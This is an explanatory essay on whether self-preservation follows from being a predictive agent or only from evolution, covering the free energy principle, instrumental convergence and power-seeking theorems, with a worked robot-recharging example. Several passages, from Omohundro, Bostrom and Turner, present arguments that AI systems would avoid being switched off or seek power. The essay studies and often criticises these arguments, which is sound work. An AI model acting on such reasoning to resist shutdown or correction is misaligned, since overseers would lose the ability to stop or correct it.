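# Does self-preservation follow from being a predictive agent, or only from evolution?

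## What the question asks

Self-preservation is behaviour that makes a system's own continuation more likely, whatever causes the behaviour. Nearly every living thing shows it. Animals eat, run from predators and rest their injuries, and plants close the pores in their leaves when water runs short. Philosophers, biologists and artificial intelligence researchers disagree about why. Part of the disagreement concerns predictive agents, which use a model to predict what they will sense and choose their actions based on those predictions. An animal with a brain is plausibly one, and so is a robot that plans its route from a map. The question is whether being a predictive agent is enough for self-preservation, or whether self-preservation comes from something else, most obviously evolution by natural selection.

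The answer matters most for agents that did not evolve. If prediction is enough, every predictive agent that lasts tends to protect itself, including artificial ones, and designing one to be indifferent to its own end is close to a contradiction. If self-preservation comes only from evolution, an agent made some other way need not protect itself, however well it predicts. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun drew the second conclusion in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, arguing that artificial systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

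The question also matters to biologists. If prediction is enough to produce self-preservation, they could in principle explain why a bacterium swims away from a poison by studying how the bacterium works now. If self-preservation requires selection, they would also need to know what happened to its ancestors.

### Four things that go by one name

People use the word "self-preservation" for at least four things, and an argument can easily start with one of them and finish with another.

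The least demanding is persistence, which means only that a system continues to exist, whether or not it does anything to make that happen. A granite boulder persists for millions of years because it is hard. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts rocks, trees and societies among the things that remain the kind of thing they are over time. But a tree, unlike a boulder, also does things that keep it going. For example, it closes its pores, so it loses less water and lives longer. This is self-preservation in the sense defined above, because that definition depends only on the effects of what the tree does, not on whether the tree wants anything.

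Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to other goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an artificial agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. If that agent also tries to get a boat to reach the island, getting the boat is an instrumental goal.

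Survival can be a final goal or an instrumental one. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the instrumental case. He argues that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess while it is off. Bostrom observes that humans often seem to value their survival as a final goal as well. He adds that designers could build an agent that places no final value on its survival, but that it would still have instrumental reasons to survive in a fairly wide range of conditions. He also dislikes Omohundro's use of the word "drive" for such instrumental reasons. People fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but one would not normally say that they have a drive to do it.

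An instrumental goal, such as filing a tax return, lasts only as long as the reason for it. If a machine wants to keep running only so that good chess gets played, it loses that reason when another machine will play equally well in its place. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would still have a reason to keep running.

A boulder persists without preserving itself, a tree preserves itself without wanting to, and a person can want very much to live and still smoke. The question about predictive agents is about self-preserving behaviour. Survival as an instrumental goal and survival as a final goal are two of its possible causes.

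### Some terms from statistics and biology

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden causes in the world produce what an agent senses. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) gives the example of a farmer who has to judge the quality of the soil from crop yields alone. The farmer's model contains the probability that the soil is good to begin with, the probability of each yield on each kind of soil, and the effect of fertiliser on next year's soil. It is called generative because it can generate simulated harvests. The farmer can also apply Bayes' rule to the model to infer from a real harvest how likely the soil is to be good.

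Surprisal is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under a model, −ln *p*. If a model of desert weather gives a dry day a probability of 0.99 and a wet day 0.01, the dry day's surprisal is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, and the wet day's is −ln 0.01, or about 4.61. An observation with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

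Surprisal measures how improbable an event is, not how surprising it feels or how dangerous it is. If a model makes a lethal event nearly certain, that event's surprisal is close to zero. Surprisal also depends on which probabilities go into the formula. In *Life as we know it*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston (2013) defines the probability of a state as the share of time the system spends in it over the long run. An outside observer could measure that without knowing what the system itself expects.

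Working out a surprisal means adding up every hidden cause that might have produced the observation, which for anything like an animal's surroundings is hopeless. Variational free energy is a computable quantity that is never lower than surprisal, so reducing it puts a ceiling on surprisal. In symbols,

*F* = −ln *p*(*x*) + *D*,

where *x* is the observation and *D*, which is never negative, measures how far the agent's belief about the hidden causes lies from the belief that Bayes' rule would give.

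In an example with invented numbers, the farmer starts out believing that good and poor soil are equally likely, and that a heavy crop has probability 0.9 on good soil and 0.1 on poor soil. The overall probability of a heavy crop is then 0.5, so when one comes in, its surprisal is 0.69. If the farmer still believes the two soils are equally likely, *D* is 0.51 and the free energy is 1.20. If the farmer moves to the correct belief, 90 per cent for good soil, *D* falls to zero and the free energy falls to 0.69, equal to the surprisal. No further change in belief can lower it, so the agent can only reduce it further by acting to bring about observations that are more probable under its model.

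(None of this is about fuel. Gottwald and Braun take care to separate variational free energy from the free energy of thermodynamics, which measures how much work one can get out of a physical system. A machine could have a flat battery and a very low variational free energy.)

Natural selection requires that individuals in a population differ, that the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring tend to inherit them. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, takes these three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Suppose some of the mice in a barn freeze when an owl passes over and others keep running. The owl catches more of the runners, so the freezers leave more young, which tend to freeze as their parents did. After enough generations, nearly every mouse in the barn freezes, without any mouse having had to understand owls.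 Selection favors survival only insofar as it leads to offspring.

### Four views, at different strengths

On the predictive view, self-preservation follows from the free energy principle, Friston's claim that any system that stays distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising variational free energy. A system that keeps its surprisal low stays in the states typical of its kind, which for a living thing are states in which it is alive.

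On the instrumental view, survival is a means to almost any end, so agents with very different final goals would share it as an instrumental goal. This thesis is called instrumental convergence, and it applies regardless of where the final goals came from.

On the evolutionary view, natural selection alone put self-preservation into living things, because ancestors that protected themselves left more offspring. On this view, there is no reason to expect self-preservation in an agent without such ancestors.

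On the metabolic view, survival matters only to precarious bodies, meaning those whose parts fall apart unless the body's own activity keeps rebuilding them. The philosopher Kathryn Nave argues in *Every body's gotta eat* (2022) that only systems that must keep finding energy to rebuild themselves have their own existence as the goal of their activity.

Each of these claims can be made in stronger or weaker forms, and the stronger forms require more proof. If predictive agency *entails* self-preservation, there can be no exceptions, so a single lasting predictive agent that did nothing to protect itself would refute the claim. The claim that predictive agency makes self-preservation *likely* allows a few exceptions, but its supporters have to specify which agents they mean, because the agents that evolved, the ones that engineers happen to build and all the ones that could exist are very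 different populations. Hardly anyone would dispute that predictive agency *allows* self-preservation, since human beings are predictive agents that protect themselves.

Friston considers any system whose long-run averages settle down and which has a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates the system's inside from its outside. He concludes that every such system "will appear to actively maintain its structural and dynamical integrity". The conclusion is very broad, and it is about how these systems appear. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) call the principle almost tautological. They ask what things must do *if* they exist, whereas many biological theories are about what things must do in order to exist. A conclusion that is true of rocks as well as rabbits may only be about persistence, in which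 case the entailment could be sound and still not answer the question about behaviour.

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing agent*, also makes the strong form of the argument. Self-evidencing is his term for a model that gathers evidence for itself by explaining what it observes, and he derives it by conceptual analysis and mathematics from what it is for a self-organising thing to exist. He says it would make no sense to describe self-evidencing as something that some organisms evolved for the sake of fitness and others did not. No fossil or breeding experiment could count against an argument of this kind. But Hohwy also describes a more modest approach, on which prediction is an ability that certain organisms evolved because it solved certain problems for them. A supporter of the evolutionary view can accept all of this second approach, and hold that selection both produced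 the ability to predict and determined what it would be used to protect.

Defenders of the instrumental view mostly claim only that self-preservation is likely. Bostrom applies the claim to many agents and a wide range of final goals and situations, but not to all of them. Omohundro, as quoted by Boudry and Friederich, expects AIs to have a strong drive toward self-preservation "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise".

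The evolutionary view combines two claims, that prediction is not enough for self-preservation and that only selection is. They need separate arguments. Someone who holds the instrumental view can accept the first claim, since an agent also needs a goal, and still deny that the agent must have evolved. Taken literally, the second claim is a little too strong even for the view's defenders. Maarten Boudry, in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, tells readers not to expect an instinct for self-preservation in AI systems unless people let those systems evolve through blind natural selection. He also warns engineers against programming such a drive in, so he evidently thinks they could. He denies that the drive arises on its own once a system is intelligent enough.

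### A robot with a low battery

A robot that does jobs is low on battery. If it keeps working, it finishes one job today but has a 0.5 probability of losing power for good. If it recharges, it finishes no job today but is certain to keep running. Its generative model is accurate, so it predicts the results of both options correctly.

Recharging raises the robot's chance of continuing from 0.5 to 1, so it counts as self-preservation whatever causes it. One possible cause is that the robot's final goal is to finish jobs, and it recharges so that it can do more of them later in the week. Or its final goal might be to stay on. An engineer might have written a rule that sends it to the charger whenever the battery drops below a fifth, in which case it has no goal about survival. Or the factory might have spent years copying the control programs of whichever robots were still running at the end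 of each month, with small random changes, until nearly all of its robots recharged early. A supporter of the predictive view would add that the robot's model might include an expectation of finding itself running, which the robot then acts to make true.

Somebody who sees only the trip to the charger cannot tell these apart. Changing the circumstances helps a bit. Suppose no more jobs will come in after today, and the robot's model includes this fact. A robot that recharges only to do later jobs now has no reason to recharge, so it carries on working. All the others still go to the charger.

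## The case that lasting predictive agents must preserve themselves

A goldfish could be in a pond or on a lawn, but a living one is nearly always in water, and its temperature, salt level and blood oxygen stay within narrow limits. The predictive view starts from the fact that things that last keep returning to a small part of the range of states open to them. Its supporters argue from there, partly with mathematics, that a lasting agent acts to keep itself in existence. None of the steps involves the goldfish's ancestors, so the view competes with the evolutionary one.

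### From lasting to low surprisal

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) give the opening steps of this case with very little mathematics in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*. An organism has to keep its internal conditions stable to survive, so one that survives keeps returning to a limited set of states, called its attracting set. At a random moment, it is almost certainly in one of these states. Corcoran and colleagues even identify an organism's phenotype, meaning its characteristic form and behaviour, with these typical states.

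If the probability of a state is the share of time the system spends in it, we can calculate the state's surprisal. Suppose a goldfish sometimes jumps, and so spends one minute in every thousand out of water. Being in water then has a surprisal of about 0.001, and being out of it about 6.91. The average, weighted by time, is about 0.008. This is the fish's entropy, which measures how widely its states are spread. A goldfish that spent half its time out of water would have an entropy of 0.69, but it would die. If a thing can last only in a few kinds of state, and it does last, its average surprisal must be low.

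The surprisal of a sensation depends on what kind of creature is having it. A cat spends hours on the lawn, so for a cat the lawn has low surprisal and the bottom of the pond has high surprisal. Corcoran and colleagues make the same point about fish and land animals.

So far, the numbers only record where goldfish have been, and one could make the same sort of record for a boulder. The argument becomes a claim about activity once it includes disturbances. Salts leak through the fish's gills, currents push it, and the water warms and cools. Random disturbances like these tend to scatter a system across more and more states, and the fish's entropy would climb if nothing opposed them. Because its entropy stays low for years, something must be opposing them.

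### How staying put comes to look like inference

Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, gives a general formula for what opposes them. It covers any system that random disturbances keep jostling but whose long-run statistics have settled down. The average motion of such a system has two parts. One part carries it towards more probable states, just fast enough to cancel the scattering. The other carries it around among states that are equally probable. In symbols,

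average motion = (*Q* − Γ) × (slope of surprisal),

where Γ is the strength of the disturbances and *Q* stands for the circling. Friston says that most of the monograph rests on this result. In his 2013 paper, Friston compares the motion to walking up a winding mountain path, where height is probability.

The simplest case has no circling. Suppose that when a body's temperature strays from normal by *x* degrees, the body pulls it back at a rate *kx*, while random disturbances of strength Γ knock it about. Over time the temperature settles into a bell curve around normal, and the surprisal of a departure *x* is *kx*²/2Γ plus a constant. The slope of that is *kx*/Γ. Multiply by −Γ, as the formula requires, and the result is −*kx*, which is the pull towards normal that the example began with. One can therefore describe the body as correcting its temperature, or as moving down its own surprisal,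 and the two descriptions predict exactly the same motion. (A marble in a shaken bowl obeys the same equation, which is one reason critics suspect that the theory only redescribes survivors.)

The next step requires a boundary between the system and everything else, called a Markov blanket, which is made up of sensory states and active states. The outside world affects the sensory states, which affect the inside. The inside affects the active states, which affect the outside world. In a cell, Friston treats the surface as sensory and the protein filaments just beneath it as active. A submarine has the same structure. The sea moves the gauge needles, the crew read the gauges and turn the controls, and the rudder and propeller push on the sea. Someone who already knew the state of every gauge and control would learn nothing more about the sea from knowing what the crew were thinking.

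Not everything has such a boundary. Friston rules out a candle flame, because gas streaming off its surface destroys any arrangement of molecules there almost at once. A flame can burn steadily all evening, so lasting is not sufficient for the argument to apply. The relations that make up the boundary must also change slowly compared with what goes on inside it. (Living bodies rebuild their boundaries too, though more slowly, and the metabolic view builds its case on that rebuilding.)

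Together, the blanket and the formula imply that the internal and active states move, on average, down the slope of surprisal, even though that slope depends on external states that the internal ones cannot reach directly. Friston remarks that both kinds of state seem to know their own position relative to the world beyond the blanket. His explanation is that each state of the blanket corresponds to a most likely internal state and a range of likely external states, so an observer can treat the internal state as representing a belief about the external ones. The internal states then do roughly what perception does, keeping the belief in line with the evidence, while the active states change the evidence so that it agrees better with the belief. Both reduce variational free energy, which is surprisal plus the gap *D* between the belief and the one that Bayes' rule would give.

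In one version of the argument, Friston defines the belief so that *D* is always zero, which makes free energy and surprisal the same by definition. He acknowledges that this "could be read as a mathematical 'sleight of hand'". He then moves to a version in which the belief is only approximate and *D* can be above zero, which he finds useful for simulations.

Friston also tried out the reading on a simulated soup of particles that influence one another. He picked out a cluster with a Markov blanket and found that the states inside it carried information about the movement of particles outside. Over the last 512 seconds of the simulation, the real movement outside was almost always within the 90 per cent confidence band that he computed from the states inside. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method searches for the combinations of inside and outside states that correlate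 most strongly. It also shows only that an observer could infer the movement outside from the states inside. A case for self-preservation would need to show that the cluster held together because of that information, which the analysis did not test.

Friston has stated the conclusion in two ways. In the older version, living things must reduce free energy, because otherwise their entropy would grow without limit and they could not go on existing. Friston found this "somewhat tautological" and reversed it in 2013, arguing that any system that exists will appear to reduce free energy. The older version sounds like a requirement for survival, whereas the newer one describes how existing systems look. Friston's *The Physics of ‘As If’* uses "as if" to mean a mathematical equivalence that can be interpreted in several ways. So far, then, the "must" in this section's title means only that if a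 thing has lasted and has a blanket, it can be described as reducing free energy.

### Evidence for oneself

Hohwy's *The self-evidencing brain* interprets the same mathematics philosophically. He takes the term "self-evidencing" from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used it for a pattern in ordinary explanation. For example, someone sees a footprint in the snow outside their window, and the best explanation is a burglar. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is the evidence for the burglar. This reasoning is circular but harmless. It becomes a problem if a neighbour suggests that pranksters made the print, because the person cannot then use their belief in the burglar to show that the print is genuine.

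Statisticians measure this kind of support by a model's evidence, which is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lowering surprisal raises the evidence for the model by the same amount on a logarithmic scale. A model can gain evidence in two ways, which Hohwy identifies as perception and action. Someone who suspects a burglar, for example, can revise the suspicion after seeing the snow, or can go and look for more prints.

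Hohwy derives self-preservation by identifying the agent with the model. If the agent is a model of its world, evidence for the model is evidence that the agent exists, and an agent that seeks out the sensations its model predicts is gathering evidence for its own existence. The argument needs this identification because gaining evidence is not in itself self-preservation. The burglar hypothesis also gains evidence from the footprint, but it does not preserve itself by doing so.

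In *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (MIT Press, February 2026), Hohwy bases an account of human life, from perception to wisdom, on this idea. On what he calls the low road, researchers study one ability after another, find prediction at work in each, and slowly gain confidence in the general theory. Hohwy takes the high road and derives self-evidencing a priori, without appeal to observation. He compares the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, from which physicists derive the paths of moving bodies. On his account, experiments bear only on particular theories about how a brain or a machine implements the principle.

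Hohwy's denial that self-evidencing evolved rests on this derivation. If self-evidencing follows from existing as a self-organising thing, there was never a population of organisms without it for selection to work on. In *Conscious self-evidencing*, Hohwy describes the reasoning as a transcendental argument, meaning one about the conditions that must hold for something to be possible. The argument is a serious objection to the evolutionary view if every step is sound, but it has no other support. Hohwy accepts this, writing that his case is only as strong as each step of the a priori argument. He also allows that whether the principle applies to a given system depends on how one describes the system.

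Hohwy explains that the "self" in "self-evidencing" refers in the first instance to a circular process, in which a model explains an observation that then becomes evidence for that model, rather than to a person or a body. He treats what people ordinarily call the self as the part of the larger model that represents causes of sensation within the agent. So a self-evidencing agent maintains the fit between a model and its observations. For a goldfish, this is much the same as staying alive, because its model assigns high probability to the observations a living fish in water would make. Whether maintaining that fit would also preserve an agent with a different model depends on what the model predicts.

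Corcoran and colleagues themselves raise a further gap in the argument, which is that an agent could change its model to suit the world instead of acting to keep the model true. A goldfish on a lawn could lower its surprisal by flipping back into the pond, but mathematically it could also do so by coming to expect to be on a lawn. Corcoran and colleagues reply that an organism that went along with every change around it would soon lose the boundary that separates it from its surroundings, so some of its expectations must resist change. When the senses contradict one of these expectations, the organism acts until they agree with it. Among them Corcoran and colleagues count a deeply ingrained "expectation to survive", which they equate with the expectation of keeping average surprisal low over the long run. Expectations here are probabilities built into an organism, so a bacterium can have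 them without thinking.

The argument depends heavily on that reply, which turns a description of things that last into an account of why an agent struggles to survive. The reply also brings natural selection back in, because Corcoran and colleagues say that selection shaped many of these expectations. The origin of the preference for staying alive has its own literature.

### Acting before the need arises

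A creature that only corrected errors after they happened would not live long. If it reacted to a fox only when blood loss lowered its blood pressure, it would already have been bitten. In 1988 the physiologists Sterling and Eyer introduced the word allostasis, "stability through change", for regulation that acts in advance. Corcoran and colleagues point out that there was evidence of such regulation before the word existed. Ivan Pavlov, in the digestive research that won him the Nobel prize, found that the stomach and pancreas release their enzymes before food arrives.

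Corcoran and colleagues' main example is an animal that notices a predator. Its heart races and its body starts to burn fuel, although nothing inside the body is wrong yet. The alarm itself creates a departure from normal, because a pounding heart has high surprisal judged by the animal's usual condition. This seems to conflict with a theory on which organisms avoid surprisal. Corcoran and colleagues answer with a hierarchy taken from Stephan and colleagues. At the bottom, reflexes hold each bodily quantity near an expected range. Circuits above the reflexes set that range, and can shift or widen it when they predict trouble, just as the expected body temperature rises and falls over the day. The animal tolerates a racing heart now because its model predicts that it will otherwise be eaten, a state with much higher surprisal.

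The same reasoning covers plans. A hungry person can order fast food from next door or buy ingredients and cook. The fast food would end the hunger sooner, so an agent that reduced its present error as fast as possible would never cook. Corcoran and colleagues explain cooking by the agent's longer-range expectations about health, money or company. This explanation is coherent, but an expectation of eating soon would have explained choosing the fast food equally well. The explanation is informative only if we can find out what the person expects without inferring it from the choice.

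### Scoring a plan

Variational free energy scores beliefs against observations that the agent already has. For a plan there are no observations yet, so active inference uses expected free energy, which an agent computes from the observations it predicts. A plan's score is

*G*(plan) = KL[*Q*(*o* | plan) ‖ *P*(*o*)] + expected ambiguity,

and a lower score is better. *Q*(*o* | plan) is the probability the agent gives to each observation *o* if it follows the plan. *P*(*o*) is its preference prior, the probability it assigns to the observation in advance. The first term is the risk. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another: for each possible observation, multiply *Q* by ln(*Q*/*P*), then add up the results. It is zero when the plan leads to exactly the observations that the agent prefers, in exactly the preferred proportions.

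Ambiguity is the uncertainty an agent would still have about its observations if it knew the true state of the world. A fuel gauge that reads full or empty at random, whatever is in the tank, has an ambiguity of ln 2, or about 0.69, while a perfect gauge has none. Because ambiguity adds to the score, other things being equal, such an agent prefers to go where its senses are informative. Friston compares this to looking for lost keys under a lamp post.

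(In Friston's monograph the risk term compares hidden states, not observations. The difference matters when observations are a poor guide to the state of the world. It makes none in the example that follows, where each state produces its own unmistakable observation.)

The robot with the low battery in the earlier example has a 0.5 probability of losing power permanently if it keeps working and zero if it recharges. We assume that its possible observations are "running" and "off", and that a perfect power gauge makes the ambiguity zero. We also assume that its preference prior assigns 0.99 to "running" and 0.01 to "off".

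For carrying on, *Q* is 0.5 and 0.5, so the risk is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.34 + 1.96, or about 1.61 nats.

For recharging, *Q* is 1 and 0, so the risk is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats (the unit that comes from using natural logarithms). Recharging has the lower score, so the robot goes to the charger.

This calculation does not include jobs, so the robot would go to the charger even with no more work to come. Its preference for running is not a means to anything else. Corcoran and colleagues regard this as a general advantage of active inference. A theorist does not have to add value or reward separately, because the states an agent expects to occupy are the ones that are valuable for it.

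Friston's agents choose plans at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as a plan's score rises. With these two scores, the robot would recharge about 83 per cent of the time and carry on about 17 per cent of the time. A robot that always chose the plan with the lowest score would recharge every time. Oddly, the calculation also treats "off" as one more observation, although a robot that is off can't observe anything. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it means the model must represent the robot's end as a possible outcome, which not every predictive model has to do.

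Friston connects the score to the earlier argument about things that last by identifying the preference prior with the system's long-run probabilities. On that reading, the 0.99 would be the share of time the robot typically spends running, and the robot prefers running because that is what it typically does. He then shows that expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprisal of the system's future states. In his view, an agent that minimises expected free energy will hold together, and anything that holds together will appear to minimise it.

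But the ceiling applies only to times far enough ahead that the system's starting point no longer makes a difference. When a robot with a nearly flat battery is deciding what to do this afternoon, its starting charge still matters a great deal. The mathematics of lasting things does not by itself show that the robot will score its plans this way, so in practice the modeller assumes it. In what Friston calls a "pragmatic move", the modeller writes down the system's long-run probabilities as preferences and works out its behaviour from them, instead of working out the probabilities from the behaviour. This is a good way to build an agent, but it means that whether the robot goes to the charger depends on a number that somebody chose.

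### Instrumental convergence in the same notation

Roman Leventov, who writes about AI safety, has argued that active inference formalises instrumental convergence. The formula shows why this is attractive. Suppose the preference prior is about finished jobs or chess, rather than about staying on. A machine that is off will usually fail to bring about the observations it prefers, so plans that end with it off will usually carry a high risk. The ambiguity term gives the agent a reason to seek information, whatever it prefers. Survival and knowledge are therefore useful under many priors.

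If survival enters the model this way, the instrumental view already explains it. The agent keeps itself running for the sake of chess, and the formula expresses that in mathematical terms. For the predictive view to hold, the agent must expect to continue existing simply because it is a lasting predictive agent. Active inference can express both views, which makes it a useful common notation, but it does not settle which one explains a particular agent's behavior, or how many priors staying on actually helps an agent fulfil.

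Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, tries to link prediction to self-preservation in more detail. He describes an agent as balancing curiosity, which has to do with errors in its predictions, and empowerment. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its future states. A working robot that can reliably reach either of two rooms has an empowerment of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, over that choice, while a robot that is off has none because nothing it does makes any difference. An agent driven to seek empowerment therefore has a reason to stay on. Kapelko assigns each of six supposed instrumental goals, including getting resources and avoiding interference, to curiosity, empowerment or either one. Self-preservation is the only goal he assigns to both together.

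Kapelko calls this an empirical result, but it is a table of correspondences, and he ran no experiment. He also starts from the premise that the fundamental goal of any living system is to maintain its own existence, so it is unsurprising that self-preservation fits the scheme. Empowerment is not a term in the expected free energy formula above, so an agent could minimise that score without generally trying to keep its options open. Kapelko also concludes that agency is quite likely to arise by itself when developers train large models, because neural networks can approximate his agency function efficiently. But networks can efficiently approximate a vast number of smooth functions, so this does not show that training will produce this one. His suggestion about how to translate between the two vocabularies may be useful, but it is not independent evidence that predictive agents protect themselves.

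### What the conclusion needs

The argument that lasting predictive agents must preserve themselves needs all of the following premises.

- The system's long-run statistics settle down. For anything mortal this has to mean over some stretch of its life, because a robot that can lose power for good will, in a long enough run, spend nearly all its time off. Friston confines his own 2013 treatment to processes that last from seconds to hours.
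- A Markov blanket separates the system from its surroundings, and it changes slowly compared with what happens inside.
- The model that the agent predicts with matches the states that the agent typically occupies. This is what allows Hohwy to identify the agent with the model. A weather forecaster's computer has an excellent model of storms, which is not a model of the computer.
- The states the model makes probable are ones in which the agent goes on existing, and the model represents the agent's end as a different and improbable outcome.
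- The agent holds on to that expectation when the evidence goes against it, and changes the world before it changes its mind.
- It chooses plans by expected free energy, or by some rule that ranks them in a similar way.
- Some available action really does improve its chances, and its model predicts this correctly.

The first two premises are enough for Friston's claim that a system will *appear* to maintain itself, and many things satisfy them. A robot that goes to the charger for the reason the predictive view gives must also satisfy the other five. Of those five, ordinary predictive ability guarantees at most the last, and only where a helpful action exists. An agent can predict the consequences of its own shutdown perfectly and still not assign shutdown a low probability. None of the seven premises refers to natural selection, and in that sense Hohwy is right that the argument can do without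 it. But the fourth and fifth, a strong expectation of continuing to exist and a refusal to give it up, are close to what most people mean by a will to survive.

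## The case that almost any goal gives a reason to survive

On the instrumental view, an agent has a reason to survive if it has a final goal that concerns the future and can foresee that being stopped would probably set that goal back. The agent does not have to expect to survive or value survival for its own sake. The view therefore applies even to machines that never evolved.

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro used economics to argue that almost any goal gives a reason to survive. He expected advanced AI systems to try to behave like rational economic agents, and thought this would lead them to protect themselves from harm, guard their goals against change and acquire resources. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes these drives as instrumental subgoals, which a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts them. In his example, a chess-playing machine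 tries to stay on even though survival is not part of its goal, which is to win as many games as possible against good players.

Bostrom puts the argument more cautiously. An agent whose goal is partly about the future can often do more to achieve it later if it still exists, which gives it a reason now to try to survive. Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so we can infer little about a machine's final goal from its intelligence. We may still be able to infer something about the means it will choose, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that survival is useful.

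Prediction therefore matters in this view, but less than in the predictive view. A thermostat can't protect itself in order to keep a room warm, because it foresees nothing. But even a program that predicts its own shutdown perfectly has no instrumental reason to prevent it if the shutdown would affect none of its goals.

### What a recharge is worth

The robot with the low battery shows how much depends on the details. Suppose its final goal is that as many jobs as possible get finished, and that *V* more jobs would follow if it were still running tomorrow. If it carries on working, it finishes one job today and has a 0.5 chance of being around for the rest, so carrying on is worth

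1 + 0.5*V* jobs.

Recharging is worth *V* jobs, because the robot finishes nothing today but is certain to be running tomorrow. Carrying on is worth 1 + 0.5*V* jobs, so the robot should recharge only when *V* is greater than 2. With ten jobs to come, recharging is worth ten and carrying on is worth six. With one job to come, recharging is worth one and carrying on is worth one and a half, so the robot should risk its existence to finish today's job.

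The threshold also depends on the danger. If carrying on had a 0.01 chance of ending the robot, it should recharge only if it had more than 100 jobs left. By contrast, the robot in the active inference calculation preferred the charger even with no work left, because its preference prior favored running rather than completing jobs.

Survival can be useful to an agent and still not be worth pursuing. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks that people often move from saying that something is useful to saying that it is worth pursuing. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence contains the same step, from what would raise an agent's chances of success to what many agents are likely to pursue.

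Even the claim about usefulness depends on how the agent scores success. If the robot only had to finish at least one job this week, it could do that today, and surviving until tomorrow would then add nothing. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues more generally that Bostrom's case needs an account of what it is to promote a goal.

### An equally good replacement

Now suppose that a second robot, just as good, will do the remaining jobs if the first one loses power. Carrying on is worth 1 + 0.5*V* + 0.5*V*, or 1 + *V* jobs, and recharging is still worth *V*. Carrying on is therefore worth one job more, however large *V* is. The robot has as much work ahead of it as before and predicts the future just as well, but it no longer has a reason to recharge.

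The first robot still has some reason to survive if its replacement is worse. If the second robot would complete only nine tenths of the remaining jobs, the first should recharge when *V* is greater than 20.

This result assumes that the robot's goal is for the jobs to be finished, no matter who finishes them. If its goal were to finish jobs *itself*, the replacement's work would not count and the threshold would return to 2. The two goals would produce the same behaviour in a factory with one robot, so an engineer could easily give a robot one goal while meaning to give it the other.

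Bostrom accepts that preserving one particular machine need not matter much to software agents, because they can switch bodies or make exact copies of themselves. He thinks it matters more that some agent with the same goal carries on, and he suggests that continuity of goals might be a key part of what survival means for such agents.

### Why most reward functions favour staying on

The argument so far covers one goal at a time. Showing that *almost any* goal gives a reason to survive requires a survey of the possible goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does this for a simple agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function, which lists how much each state is worth to the agent, serves as its final goal.

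In a simplified version of the paper's diagram, the agent starts at a fork. One path leads to a state called "off", which the agent can never leave. The other leads along a corridor to two rooms, and the agent can stay in either one forever. If the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future, only where it ends up matters, so it goes to whichever of "off" and the two rooms has the highest reward.

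There are six ways to assign three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, to the three resting places. "Off" gets the 3 in two of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other four, so the agent avoids being off in four cases out of six. If the corridor led to 99 rooms, "off" would have the highest reward in only one arrangement in a hundred. This holds without assuming that being off is bad. "Off" gets the top reward as often as any single room does, and the agent usually avoids it only because there are more rooms.

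Turner and colleagues prove a general version by considering every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among states. If the agent could settle permanently in at least two places other than shutdown, at least as many shuffled versions favour ending up elsewhere as favour shutdown, and for some reward functions strictly more do. An agent can't leave shutdown once it enters, so avoiding it as a final destination means never entering it. In the video game Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player. Turner and colleagues keep the game's rules but ignore its scoring, and they show that most reward functions favour staying alive, although most of them look nothing like the original score.

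They connect this to power, which they define as the ability to achieve a range of goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is off averages 1/2, because it can only get the reward of that one state. An agent in the corridor averages 2/3, because it can choose the better of two rooms, and the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

"Most" here refers to a count of shuffled reward functions, not to the goals that engineers give machines. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their theorems also cover only agents that act optimally in a finite world whose state they can always see. The researchers expect the main conclusions to hold more widely but say they have not proved that superintelligent agents would seek power.

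Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the same counting method to challenge this argument. He replaces "off" with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. With ten states in Dreamland and two rooms down the corridor, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in ten of every twelve arrangements. If the count is a good guide to behaviour, engineers can make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If instead a sensible agent would see that ten ways of counting sheep are much the same and value them alike, then counting states was a poor guide in the original diagram too.

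Defenders can reply that Dreamland isn't much like being off, because an agent there still chooses what happens to it next. This is a good reply, since survival was useful because it gave the agent control. But it doesn't support the theorem's numbers, because how many rooms there are depends on how finely somebody divides up the world. We therefore can't use the theorem to work out what share of real agents would resist being switched off.

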